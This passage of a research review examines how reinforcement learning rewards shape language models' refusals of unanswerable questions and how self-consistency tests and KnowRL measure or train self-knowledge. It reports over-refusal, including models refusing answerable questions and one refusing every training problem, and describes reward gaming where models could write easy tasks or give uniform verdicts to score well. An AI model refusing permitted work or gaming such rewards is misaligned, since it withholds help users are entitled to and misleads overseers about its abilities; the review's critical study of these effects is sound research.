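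The labels are imperfect. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 300 and judged 86.93% of o3-mini's modifications correct, against 66.78% of GPT-4o's. About 13% of the SUM training questions may therefore train the model toward the wrong response, though all 246 questions in the SUM test set passed human checking. The two reviewers' agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.519, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If each reviewer passed about 77% of the questions, the average of the two rates above, they disagreed on roughly one question in six.

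### What the reward pays for

Song and colleagues trained the models with PPO. They added an instruction to every question telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, so refusing was always an option. Let $c$ be 1 for a correct answer, −1 for "I don't know" and 0 for anything else, and let $k$ be 1 for an answerable question and −1 for an unanswerable one. The reward is

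$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k \cdot c = 1,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If all the training problems are answerable, $k$ is always 1 and only a correct answer receives a reward. For a model with a 2% chance of guessing right, the expected reward is 0.02 for guessing and 0 for refusing. Refusing never has a higher expected reward than guessing, and the two are equal only when the model has no chance of guessing right.

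Unanswerable problems change this. Suppose a model thinks a question has probability $u$ of being unanswerable, and would get it right with probability $p$ if it were answerable. Answering earns $(1-u)p$ on average and refusing earns $u$, so refusing pays better when

$$u > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

A model that cannot tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones can only judge how likely a problem is to be unanswerable from the share of such problems in the training data. If that share is 10%, the model should refuse whenever $p$ is below 1/9, and if it is 50%, the model should refuse everything. The reward can therefore teach a model to refuse hard problems along with impossible ones, even though refusing a hard but answerable problem earns nothing.

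### Refusal rates and accuracy

On UMWP, a set of mathematical word problems that people labelled as unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% before training and 8% after it, the only pair of figures Song and colleagues give in their text. They put the largest falls at more than 80%. Refusal rates were low even before training, with averages over the unanswerable sets between 0 and about 20% in the paper's bar chart.

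They then replaced 10% of the training data with SUM problems and trained again. In each cell below, the first figure is for training on answerable problems only and the second is for training with SUM.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Refusal rate, unanswerable** | | | | |
| UMWP | 0.01 → 0.81 | 0.08 → 0.85 | 0.00 → 0.04 | 0.00 → 0.79 |
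| SelfAware | 0.01 → 0.94 | 0.09 → 0.99 | 0.16 → 0.35 | 0.01 → 0.70 |
| SUM test | 0.01 → 0.73 | 0.02 → 0.90 | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.75 |
| **Accuracy, answerable** | | | | |
| GSM8K | 0.90 → 0.88 | 0.90 → 0.85 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.83 → 0.79 |
| MATH-500 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.70 → 0.70 | 0.43 → 0.40 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.25 → 0.23 | 0.23 → 0.22 | 0.11 → 0.09 |
| Minerva | 0.24 → 0.22 | 0.23 → 0.19 | 0.17 → 0.17 | 0.17 → 0.19 |
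| AMC23 | 0.55 → 0.47 | 0.57 → 0.50 | 0.57 → 0.47 | 0.15 → 0.12 |

The three larger models learned to refuse and the smallest hardly did, although its refusal rate reached about 90% when SUM made up 30% of its data. The largest loss of accuracy, 0.10 on AMC23, is among the least certain because that test has only 40 questions. The fall from 0.90 to 0.85 on GSM8K, a set of 1,320 grade-school problems, is better evidence of a real loss.

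When SUM made up 50% of the training data, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems was about 0.45, down from 0.55 with no SUM. A model that couldn't tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones would have done best by refusing everything, and its accuracy on the answerable ones would have fallen to near zero. So the model had learned some way to tell them apart, at least in mathematics.

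### Why a test needs both kinds of question

A model that refuses every question has a perfect refusal rate on unanswerable ones. The mathematics results limit how much of the gains indiscriminate refusal could explain, because a model with 85% accuracy on GSM8K can have refused at most 15% of its questions. The results don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from refusals and how much from new mistakes.

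*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* tests refusals of factual questions using only SelfAware's 1,032 unanswerable questions and does not report refusals on the 2,337 answerable ones. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's 99% refusal rate might mean that it recognizes unanswerable questions almost perfectly, or that after training on mathematics it refuses nearly every factual question. Its refusal rate on the answerable questions would show which explanation is correct.

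A model trained to refuse some questions can also refuse ones it could have answered. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that had learned to refuse factual questions through a fine-tuning method called R-Tuning. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, it refused 91.3% and solved 2.4%, whereas the original model solved 83.0%. The R-Tuning model gave wrong answers to only 6.4%, the lowest rate of the five methods compared, so a test that counted only wrong answers would have ranked it first.

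In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reported refusal rates on both answerable and unanswerable questions after training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on SUM. They used supervised fine-tuning followed by GRPO, with about 30% unanswerable questions, and also rewarded the model for explaining what information was missing. Their test set, Abstain-Test, covers several subjects. The last column below is the AUROC of refusal, which for a yes-or-no signal equals (1 + U − A) / 2, where U and A are the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions.

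| Version of the model | Accuracy, answerable | Refused, answerable | Refused, unanswerable | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.45 |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 0.52 |
| Wrong refusals earn 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 0.73 |
| Wrong refusals cost 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 0.74 |

Before training, the model refused answerable questions twice as often as unanswerable ones. But it also refused 82.3% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions, which would look like good self-knowledge if considered alone.

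When the reward, like Song and colleagues', had no penalty for wrong refusals, the model refused more than a third of the answerable questions. Adding the penalty cut this to a fifth but barely changed the AUROC, so it mostly made the model refuse less and did little to help it tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Liang and colleagues say their method preserves performance on answerable questions, and accuracy on these rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. It rose to 67.5% when the training data had no unanswerable questions, which seems the fairer comparison for judging how much refusals lower accuracy. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026) also links lower accuracy on answerable questions to frequent refusals, in a model fine-tuned partly on SUM and then trained with reinforcement learning.

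### Questions nobody can answer and questions this model cannot

Even as a model improves, it should keep refusing questions that nobody can answer, such as whether we are alone in the universe. Whether it should refuse a question about an obscure historical date depends on whether it can answer it correctly, which can change during training. SelfAware treats all of its answerable questions as ones a model should answer because Wikipedia contains the answers. But GPT-4 got only about 43% of them right, so some refusals that the F1 score counts as errors may have been honest.

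*Alignment for Honesty* (Yang, Chern and colleagues, 2023) counts a question as "known" to a model if that model answers it correctly. Song and colleagues took the form of their reward from this work, but changed $k$ from whether the model knows the answer to whether the question has one. They claim that models learned to recognize both defective problems and the limits of their own knowledge, but because of this change, their results are better evidence for the first claim.

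*Alignment for Honesty* measures refusals by comparing a model with its predecessor on the same questions. Write $N_{a \to b}$ for the number of questions on which the old model's response was of type $a$ and the new model's of type $b$, where the types are right (R), wrong (W) and "I don't know" (I). The *prudence* score is

$$\text{prudence} = \frac{N_{W \to I} + N_{I \to I}}{N_{W \to I} + N_{I \to I} + N_{W \to W} + N_{I \to W}}.$$

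It takes the questions that neither version answered correctly and gives the share that the new model refuses. The *over-conservativeness* score is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model replaces with a refusal:

$$\text{over-conservativeness} = \frac{N_{R \to I}}{N_{R \to R} + N_{R \to W} + N_{R \to I}}.$$

The *honesty* score is the average of prudence and one minus over-conservativeness. Always refusing and never refusing both score 50%.

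In the main experiment, Llama-2-Chat-13B started with prudence and over-conservativeness both at zero. The method with the highest honesty score sampled ten answers to each training question, replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know", and fine-tuned the model on all ten. Prudence rose to 67.7% and over-conservativeness to 15.9%, for an honesty score of 75.9%, while accuracy fell from 73.7% to 68.9%. Another method, which put a numerical confidence before known answers, reached 87.3% prudence on questions about papers published after the model's training and 5.1% over-conservativeness on questions the model could very probably answer.

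These scores work best when training changes a model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge, but reinforcement learning often changes both. If the old model got a problem wrong and the new one could solve it but refuses, the refusal wrongly counts as prudent. The new model's refusal wrongly counts as over-conservative if the old model only guessed the right answer. Sampling repeatedly from both versions would reduce these errors by showing how often each can solve the problem.

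### Can a model spot unanswerable questions by their wording?

The unanswerable questions in SelfAware are mostly things people ask online, while the answerable ones come from research datasets. Yin and colleagues matched the two sets for meaning, but questions that begin "Would you rather" or ask about 2050 are still easy to recognize as unanswerable. A model could do well by refusing questions that sound speculative, without assessing whether it can answer them.

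Song and colleagues argue that their models learned more than surface cues, because training on synthetic mathematics also raised refusals on SelfAware and UMWP. The SelfAware result is weak evidence because it leaves out the dataset's answerable questions. Their smallest model also refused 35% of SelfAware's unanswerable questions but only 1% of the SUM test set, so refusing SelfAware questions doesn't require the skill needed for SUM. UMWP is a better test because people labelled it, though SUM's five ways of making a problem unanswerable were modelled on UMWP's categories.

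SUM has the advantage that each unanswerable problem has an answerable original with nearly the same wording. The instructions to o3-mini also ruled out giveaways such as "unspecified" and "unknown", and allowed it to leave a problem unchanged if no plausible change was possible. Some odd wording remains, such as a modified problem that says the hands of a clock form an angle at 2:15 and then asks, "What is the previous angle?" A simple classifier trained only on the text would give a baseline for how much such wording reveals about which problems are unanswerable. Scoring each pair together would give credit only to models that answer the original and refuse the altered version.

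### Reasoning models

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of refusals, covering 20 models, 20 datasets and more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. It also includes questions that models should answer, and measures both the recall and precision of refusals. A small language model judged whether each response was a refusal, and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

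Two reasoning models had refusal recall 24% lower on average than the ordinary chat models they were built from. Kirichenko and colleagues focused on recall because precision was generally high, but F1 fell too. The drop also appeared in mathematics and science, where the reasoning models were more accurate. However, both reasoning models had learned from written examples of reasoning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

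The published checkpoints of the Tülu 3 models allow a better comparison for that purpose. Supervised fine-tuning and then DPO improved recall in most categories, though not for questions with missing context. Recall then fell during RLVR, the final stage, which rewards only correct outputs. This drop agrees with Song and colleagues' finding, and it appears in a model they did not train.

Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens. Its accuracy increased, but its refusals stayed level on one mathematics set and fell on another, UMWP. The model's reasoning often included doubts that were missing from its definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can detect internally that a problem is unsolvable and still not indicate this in their answers. The fault may lie partly in what training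 teaches a model to report, not only in what it can detect.

### Rewards that pay for refusing

If the reward is the cause, changing it should help even without unanswerable questions. Wei and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer. If a model has probability $p$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is $2p-1$, which is higher than the reward for refusing when $p$ is above 50%. If the reward for a refusal is $a$, this threshold becomes $(1+a)/2$. They tried several values of $a$ with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on CRAG, a factual question set, and gave the model retrieved documents.

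| Reward for refusing | Answering pays above | Right | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Moving from −1 to 0 reduced right answers by 3.7 points and wrong answers by 20.1 points. The last step was less favorable, reducing right answers by 6.1 points and wrong answers by only 3.6. On questions that almost none of the methods could answer, the model trained with a neutral reward refused 84.5% of the time.

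Wei and colleagues also tried rewarding the model for refusing questions outside its knowledge, which they defined as those the initial model got wrong in all 256 samples. This lowered their main score, right answers minus wrong ones, from 37.2 to 32.7 points. They attribute the drop to the labels, which stayed fixed while training changed what the model knew.

Paying for refusals can also go wrong. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, gave a small Qwen model 1 for success, 0.4 for refusing and 0 for an error, and it ended up refusing every training problem. When a model solves fewer than 40% of its problems, refusing is at first the better bet. Once it almost always refuses, it makes too few attempts to learn from. Arora and colleagues instead maximize

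$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E),$$

where $p_S$ and $p_E$ are the probabilities of success and error and $c$ sets the level of caution. The first term falls without limit as successes disappear, which keeps up the pressure to attempt problems. They trained a larger model at several levels of caution and chose among them through the prompt. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting had an error rate of 8.9%, against 79.1% when the prompt told the model always to answer, and it solved only 3.1 percentage points fewer problems.

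Their training set contained only answerable problems, so the model learned to refuse what was too hard for it. This carried over to AbstentionBench, where average F1 for refusals rose from 0.472 at a low level of caution to 0.677 at the highest. An ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen model of the same size scored 0.590. But F1 can also rise because a model refuses more of everything. On any dataset where half the questions are unanswerable, refusing all of them scores 0.667. To separate better judgment from greater caution, one would again need the refusal rate on the answerable questions. (Rewards for stated confidence, which a later section covers, avoid fixing a single threshold for refusal.)

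## Testing a model against its own judgments of what it can do

A test of refusals needs someone to decide which questions have answers. People did this for SelfAware, and another model did it for SUM. In *Line of Duty*, Kale and Nadadur avoided the need for an outside judge by having a model write tasks that it rated as feasible or infeasible for itself, then giving it the same tasks later as if they were new. They took differing verdicts on the same task as a sign of poor self-knowledge.

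### How the test works

To get an infeasible task, the researchers name one of eleven reasons in the prompt and ask the model for a task that it could not do for that reason. The reasons cover five types of self-knowledge:

- functional ceiling (too little expertise, too much computation, or an illogical task)
- contextual awareness (missing or incoherent context)
- identification of ambiguity (a vague task, or one with no scientific consensus)
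- ethical integrity (malicious or offensive requests)
- temporal perception (an unclear date, or one after the model's training data ends)

The prompts push the model toward the limits of its ability. One of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's feasible tasks was to write a story of exactly 200 words in which every third word is an adjective, every seventh is a compound and no word appears twice. When the model later receives a task, it either attempts it, which counts as judging it feasible, or rejects it and picks a reason from the list.

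Each of five models wrote 450 feasible and 450 infeasible tasks, about 90 of each for every type. Kale and Nadadur removed malformed tasks by hand and drew 400 feasible and 400 infeasible ones at random for the test. They set the sampling temperature to 1 when the models wrote the tasks, to get variety, and to 0 when the models later judged them. They ran everything with a plain prompt and again with a longer one that added a challenge and told the model to analyse the question first.

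### The matrix and its four scores

Write $N_{a,b}$ for the number of tasks with verdict $a$ at the time of writing and verdict $b$ later. The verdict is $f$ for feasible, $r$ for infeasible, and $r'$ for infeasible again but for a different reason. Kale and Nadadur published rates instead of counts, but with 400 tasks of each kind the rates determine the counts to within about ten. For GPT-4o with the longer prompt, they come to roughly this:

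| Written as | Later attempted | Later rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | $N_{f,f}$ = 316 | $N_{f,r}$ = 84 |
| Infeasible | $N_{r,f}$ = 8 | $N_{r,r}$ = 324 for the same reason, $N_{r,r'}$ = 68 for another |

*Accuracy* is the share of all tasks on which the two verdicts match, including the reason:

$$A = \frac{N_{f,f} + N_{r,r}}{N} = \frac{316 + 324}{800} = 0.80,$$

where $N$ is the total number of tasks.

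*Foresight* is the share of tasks written as infeasible that the model later rejects for the same reason. *Insight* has the same numerator but divides by everything the model later rejects:

$$F = \frac{N_{r,r}}{N_{r,f} + N_{r,r} + N_{r,r'}} = \frac{324}{400} = 0.81, \qquad I = \frac{N_{r,r}}{N_{f,r} + N_{r,r} + N_{r,r'}} = \frac{324}{476} \approx 0.68.$$

*Confidence balance* compares the two directions in which a verdict can flip. Kale and Nadadur call it overconfidence when the model rejects a task it wrote as feasible, and conservatism when it attempts one it wrote as infeasible:

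$$\text{Over} = \frac{N_{f,r}}{N_{f,f} + N_{f,r}} = 0.21, \qquad \text{Conserv} = \frac{N_{r,f}}{N_{r,f} + N_{r,r} + N_{r,r'}} = 0.02,$$

$$CB = \frac{\text{Over} - \text{Conserv}}{\max(\text{Over}, \text{Conserv})} \approx 0.90.$$

The score runs from −1 (all flips conservative) to 1 (all overconfident). Because it divides by the larger rate, it shows the direction of the flips but not how common they are. A model that flipped on a single feasible task out of 400, and on no infeasible ones, would score 1. GPT-4o scores 1 on functional ceiling, where its accuracy is fairly high (0.88).

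### Results for the five models

The last two columns below ignore the reasons and give the share of tasks on which the verdict switched between feasible and infeasible. Like the counts above, these shares are calculated from the published rates, so they could be off by a percentage point or two.

| Model | Accuracy, plain prompt | Accuracy, longer prompt | Flips, plain prompt | Flips, longer prompt |
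|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.71 | 21% | 21% |
| GPT-4o | 0.77 | 0.80 | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.74 | 16% | 18% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.73 | 9% | 12% |
| Mistral Large 24.11 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 11% | 14% |

With both prompts combined, accuracy ranges from 0.71 for GPT-4o mini to 0.78 for GPT-4o and Mistral Large. The best result in any single setting is 0.80.

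The abstract of *Line of Duty* states that even frontier models are unsure of their own capabilities "more than 80% of the time", but the results table shows about 20% disagreement in the best settings and 30% in the worst. The body of the paper also uses the 20% figure. An ambiguous sentence in the conclusion may explain the mix-up. It states that the best models "cannot accurately judge their capabilities more than 80% of the time". This can mean that they are right at most 80% of the time, which fits the table, or that they are wrong more than 80% of the time, which doesn't.

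Even 20% overstates how often the models changed their verdict on whether they could do a task, because rejecting a task twice for different reasons also counts as a disagreement. Kale and Nadadur describe their eleven reasons for rejection as mutually exclusive, but some are hard to tell apart. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a request for a five-year business plan based on a company description that mentions a "singing calculator". The recorded reason for rejecting it is incoherent context. If the model later rejected it as "illogical", that would count as a disagreement, although the model would have been right to turn the task down both times.

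This affects the paper's conclusions about which kinds of self-knowledge are weak. Mistral Large has an accuracy of only 0.57 on contextual awareness, and a foresight of 0.17. The rates imply that, of every 100 tasks it wrote as lacking proper context, it later rejected about 17 for the original reason and 65 for another, and attempted about 18. Most of the apparent weakness is therefore confusion about which label applies. The ranking of models also changes. Kale and Nadadur single out Gemini 1.5 Flash as struggling most with its own boundaries, but with the plain prompt it flipped about as rarely as any model in the study.

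All five models date from 2024. *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025) found that larger reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini contradicted themselves less than smaller models on questions about relations among 11 to 51 objects, though none was fully consistent.

### What "accuracy" and "overconfidence" mean here

*Line of Duty* measures accuracy as agreement between a model's judgment of whether it can do a task and whether it then attempts it, without checking whether the attempt succeeds. If Claude judges its own 200-word story task feasible, attempts it and breaks half the rules, the task still counts toward accuracy. Under the definition of calibration used elsewhere in this report, that would clearly be overconfidence.

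"Overconfidence" in the paper means only that the later verdict was more pessimistic than the earlier one. The model may have been right at first and too cautious afterwards. Kale and Nadadur in effect allow for this, because they interpret the score in opposite ways for different subjects. Averaged over the models, confidence balance is 0.90 for functional ceiling and 0.61 for ethical integrity. They take the functional score to mean that models overestimate their abilities when writing tasks, and the ethical score to mean that models refuse too much when asked to carry them out. Both interpretations are plausible, but each depends on an outside opinion about which verdict was right.

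### What disagreement proves and agreement doesn't

A test without labels can still prove that a model makes mistakes. Suppose a model gives two yes-or-no verdicts on each task, and each task really is either feasible or infeasible for it. Let $d$ be the share of tasks on which the verdicts differ, and $b$ the share on which they agree but are both wrong. Every disagreement contains exactly one error and every shared mistake contains two, so the error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ of the two rounds satisfy

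$$\frac{e_1 + e_2}{2} = \frac{d}{2} + b \;\geq\; \frac{d}{2}.$$

If 20% of verdicts differ, the average error is at least 10%. For GPT-4o with the longer prompt, about 11% of verdicts flipped, so the average error is at least about 6%. This makes consistency checks attractive when nobody knows the right answer. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) proposed them for such cases, for example when a program judges chess positions better than any person can.

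The argument works only if both verdicts are about the same question, which is a little doubtful in *Line of Duty*. The first verdict is an instruction that the model tried to follow. If the model is told to write a task with missing context but accidentally includes enough, its later attempt at the task is correct, and the mistake was in writing the task. Some tasks also aren't clearly feasible or infeasible. For example, Claude wrote a request for "the perfect solution to make everyone happy in society" as a vague task, and a model could reasonably attempt or decline it.

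Agreement gives no such guarantee, because $b$ can still be anything from 0 to $1-d$. With 20% disagreement, the average error could be anywhere from 10% to 90%. Suppose a model writes ten tasks it judges feasible and later attempts all ten. The same two rounds of verdicts would be 100% accurate if an answer key showed that the model can do all ten tasks, 30% accurate if it can do three, and 0% accurate if it can do none.

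*Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) builds a formal logic on this asymmetry. On a ten-question test where every answer is "a" or "b", a result can be described by three numbers: how many answers in the key are "a", how many of those the test-taker got right, and how many of the "b" answers it got right. There are 286 possible results. Once we know that the test-taker answered "a" four times and "b" six times, only 35 remain, but these still include every total score from zero to ten.

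### Models that agree with themselves and are wrong

Tan, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Can I understand what I create?*, found that a model can agree with itself without being accurate. They asked seven models to write paragraphs of a given length, then asked each model in a separate run how many words its paragraph had. With the original prompts, Mistral-7B's counts never matched the requested length. When the prompts told it to act as an expert in counting, its counts matched 63% of the time, but its paragraphs were never the requested length and its counts were never right. It had started writing the requested number in the paragraph, and then gave that number as its count.

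A model can also agree with itself by giving the same answer to everything. In another of their tasks, the models named a celebrity born on a given date and later judged whether that person was born on that date. Mistral-7B answered yes 92% of the time, the best score of the seven models. When the researchers moved the date by one day, which should have changed the verdict, its score fell to 0.04. Agreement between different models can be inflated in the same way. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found high raw agreement among models acting as safety judges, much of it because the models nearly always chose the same label, such as "safe". *Line of Duty* is less vulnerable to this problem because half of its tasks are meant to be infeasible, so a model that attempted everything would score only 0.50.

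These examples come from weak models and odd tasks, but a study of stronger models also found little connection between agreement and accuracy. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, and then to classify what they had written. They also had the models classify examples that people had labelled. The paper scales its scores so that 1 means chance, and the table converts them back to percentages.

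| Model | Disagreed with itself | Wrong by outside labels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 26.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% | 24.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9.5% | 28.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.5% | 28.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 6.5% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.5% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 23.5% |

DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself and GPT-4o did so on a third of its examples, yet their error rates on the labelled examples differ by only three points, which is within the margin of error. Self-agreement would therefore be a poor way to rank these models. This comparison isn't a direct test of the bound, because the two columns use different examples and the right-hand one covers only concepts that the model had defined correctly.

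There is also some evidence that the problem doesn't go away as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in all 15 extra samples. In the Qwen and Llama families, errors that varied between samples became much rarer with model size, while the fully repeated errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. A second model may help to catch them. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time, only 9.6% led Llama-3.1-70B to repeat the same error. (A later section covers when agreement does predict accuracy, and how training can raise one while lowering the other.)

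### Should a model set its own boundaries?

Kale and Nadadur give two main reasons for letting a model set its own limits. Fixed datasets contain human ideas about what a model can do, and a test that only sorts questions into answerable and unanswerable doesn't show why a model thinks it can't do something. They argue that limits the model sets itself give a more authentic picture.

It is fair to object that human labels don't show what a particular model can answer, since SelfAware counts many questions as answerable that GPT-4 got wrong. New tasks are also less likely than a published benchmark to be in the training data.

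But this is a reason to choose tasks that suit the model, not to have the model grade them. As with P(IK), labels can come from outside the model and still be specific to it, and this would work for many tasks in *Line of Duty*. A short program could check most of the rules in Claude's 200-word story, and running it on 30 attempts would show how feasible the task is for Claude. Outside labels are harder to get for open-ended tasks. For the ethical ones, "infeasible" means that the model should refuse, and a success rate can't show whether it should.

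Self-written tests also make models hard to compare, because each model is tested on different tasks. A model that writes very easy feasible tasks and absurd infeasible ones can easily judge them consistently. The prompts ask for tasks near the boundary, but nothing enforces this, and Kale and Nadadur note that Gemini's feasible tasks rarely went beyond common language and mathematics problems. Checkpoints of one model are hard to compare for the same reason, since a later checkpoint could score higher because it judges its abilities more accurately or because it writes more obvious tasks. Giving every checkpoint the same pool of tasks would remove this ambiguity. The ambiguity matters more once developers train on such judgments, as Kale and Dhami later did.

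### Small changes to a feasible task

A follow-up, *Mirage of Mastery* (Kale and Nadadur, 2025), tested whether a model still calls a task feasible after small changes. In each of four fields, four models each wrote 34 tasks just within their own abilities, then confirmed in a separate request that the tasks were feasible. The researchers made three altered versions of each task, 408 per model, by replacing technical terms with related ones, translating the instructions into German, Spanish or French, changing the numbers by about 15% and reordering lists. The model had to solve each altered task or declare it infeasible.

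Their main score, MIRAGE, is the share of altered tasks that the model called infeasible:

| Field | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Mistral Large | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 73% | 96% | 83% | 85% |
| Medicine | 42% | 40% | 79% | 84% |
| Technology | 31% | 42% | 88% | 82% |
| Engineering | 37% | 55% | 64% | 66% |
| All fields | 46% | 58% | 79% | 79% |

Every model reversed its judgment on over 45% of the altered tasks. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models had memorized solutions to the original tasks and mistaken this for an ability to reason.

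Memorization is only one possible explanation for these large reversals. The researchers did not check whether the original tasks or their solutions were in the training data, or whether the models could solve the originals. The prompts also differed between the two verdicts. The confirmation prompt called the task "simple" and required a one-word answer, while the final prompt required a solution as well as a verdict. Separating the effect of the alterations from that of the prompt would require testing the unaltered tasks with the final prompt too. *Line of Duty* offers a rough baseline, since GPT-4o there rejected about 21% of its own feasible tasks without any alterations. So the alterations probably mattered, but some of the 79% would likely have occurred without them.

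The altered tasks may also have been harder. If a model can barely do a task, a small increase in difficulty can make it fail, and changing every number by 15% can make a problem inconsistent when its numbers have to fit together. Kale reports in the 2026 conference version that experts checked the altered tasks and removed those that had become harder because of vocabulary or inconsistent data, which answers part of this objection.

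A second score, SKEW, is the share of pairs with different verdicts, counting all pairs drawn from a task and its three alterations. Its published values look unreliable. If Mistral Large rejected 96% of the altered science tasks, its SKEW for science must be at least about 0.48, but the table lists 0.34.

### Six ways to measure what a model knows

Disagreement can also count against the measuring method. Zhao, Köksal and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?*, compared six methods for deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question:

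- the probability of the answer's tokens
- the model's stated confidence
- a classifier trained on the model's internal activations
- asking the model whether its answer is correct
- asking whether it needs more information
- adding a "none of the above" option and seeing whether the model picks it

Each method sorts questions into known and unknown, so any two can be compared on the same model and 1,000 questions. The most similar pair, "more information" and "none of the above", sorted 62% to 89% of questions the same way, depending on the model and dataset. For Mistral-7B on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, stated confidence and "none of the above" sorted only 7% of questions the same way. If both methods are meant to detect the same thing, the bound above implies that their average error there is at least 46%.

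Much of this disagreement may come from the methods' cut-offs. Token probability and stated confidence each give a number, and the researchers use a separate set of questions to choose the cut-off for "known". Some cut-offs were as high as 0.98, which rejects almost everything, or as low as 0.01, which accepts almost everything. With cut-offs that far apart, two methods could rank the questions similarly and still contradict each other on most of them. AUROC needs no cut-off, so it would show whether the underlying signals really conflict.

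Each method was also unstable on its own. When Zhao and colleagues asked Mistral-7B whether its answer was correct, shuffling the answer options changed its verdict on 37% of the MMLU questions. Some of these changes may be legitimate, because shuffling can change the answer that the model is judging. But the usual score for this method, the F1 of its "unknown" verdicts against the answer key, was 0.50 with the original prompts and averaged the same with the altered ones. Two checkpoints could likewise have the same F1 but disagree about which questions they can answer.

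## KnowRL, thirty rounds of training on a model's own feasibility judgments

In KnowRL, Kale and Dhami use self-agreement, previously a test, as a training reward. The model writes tasks, judges several times whether it could do each one, and is rewarded according to how often those judgments agree. They ran thirty rounds on two small open-weight models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, and tested each model before training and after every fifth round. Scores rose on a test of self-agreement and on SelfAware, whose labels come from people. The overall rises are too large to be sampling noise, but a model could raise either score without getting better at judging what it can do.

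### One round of training

Training starts from 100 *seed tasks*, 50 feasible and 50 infeasible, which the model writes and people check. For a feasible task, the model makes three attempts and graduate-level students check the solutions. For an infeasible one, the model explains why it can't do the task, and the researchers check the explanation. Kale and Dhami's description of KnowRL as free of external supervision is true only after this step.

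One run then goes as follows:

1. The model sees three example tasks and writes new ones, either all feasible or all infeasible. The researchers repeat this 10 to 15 times to collect about 50 to 60 tasks. In later rounds, the examples also include earlier tasks on which the model's judgments agreed strongly.
2. The model judges each task eight times. The prompt tells it to analyse the task before it answers "feasible" or "infeasible".
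3. The share of the eight judgments on the majority side becomes the task's reward.
4. Reinforce++, a reinforcement learning algorithm related to GRPO, updates the model so that outputs with above-average rewards become more likely.

Each round has one run for feasible tasks and one for infeasible tasks. Thirty rounds therefore involve roughly 3,000 to 3,600 tasks and eight times as many judgments.

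### The reward counts votes, not correct answers

For a task $x$ with judgments $y_1, \dots, y_8$, the reward is

$$r(x) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathbf{1}\,[\,y_i = \text{majority verdict}\,].$$

The reward is 6/8 = 0.75 if six of the eight judgments agree, whether they are "feasible" or "infeasible". It does not depend on which kind of task the model was trying to write or whether it could do the task.

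If the model sets out to write an infeasible task and then calls it feasible all eight times, the task earns the maximum reward of 1, even though the model has contradicted itself. The self-agreement test that Kale and Dhami use for evaluation would count it as an error. One advantage of this mismatch is that training doesn't directly reward the score in the results table.

The reward has a narrow range. A four-four tie earns 0.5, and judgments made by coin flip would earn 0.64 on average. A model that called every task feasible would earn 1 every time. (The next section covers training runs that collapse onto this kind of solution.)

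KnowRL also assigns the reward to a task rather than to any single judgment. The paper describes the update in terms of tasks and their rewards, so the update should most directly affect the tasks the model writes. The model learns to write tasks on which its verdicts agree, which it can do without getting better at judging feasibility.

### Eight judgments at temperature zero

It is unclear how the eight judgments could disagree, because the paper's appendix lists a temperature of 0 for them. At that setting a model always picks its most probable next token, so eight runs of the same prompt should give the same verdict unless small numerical differences between runs change it. Nearly every task would then earn 1, and the model would learn almost nothing from the update.

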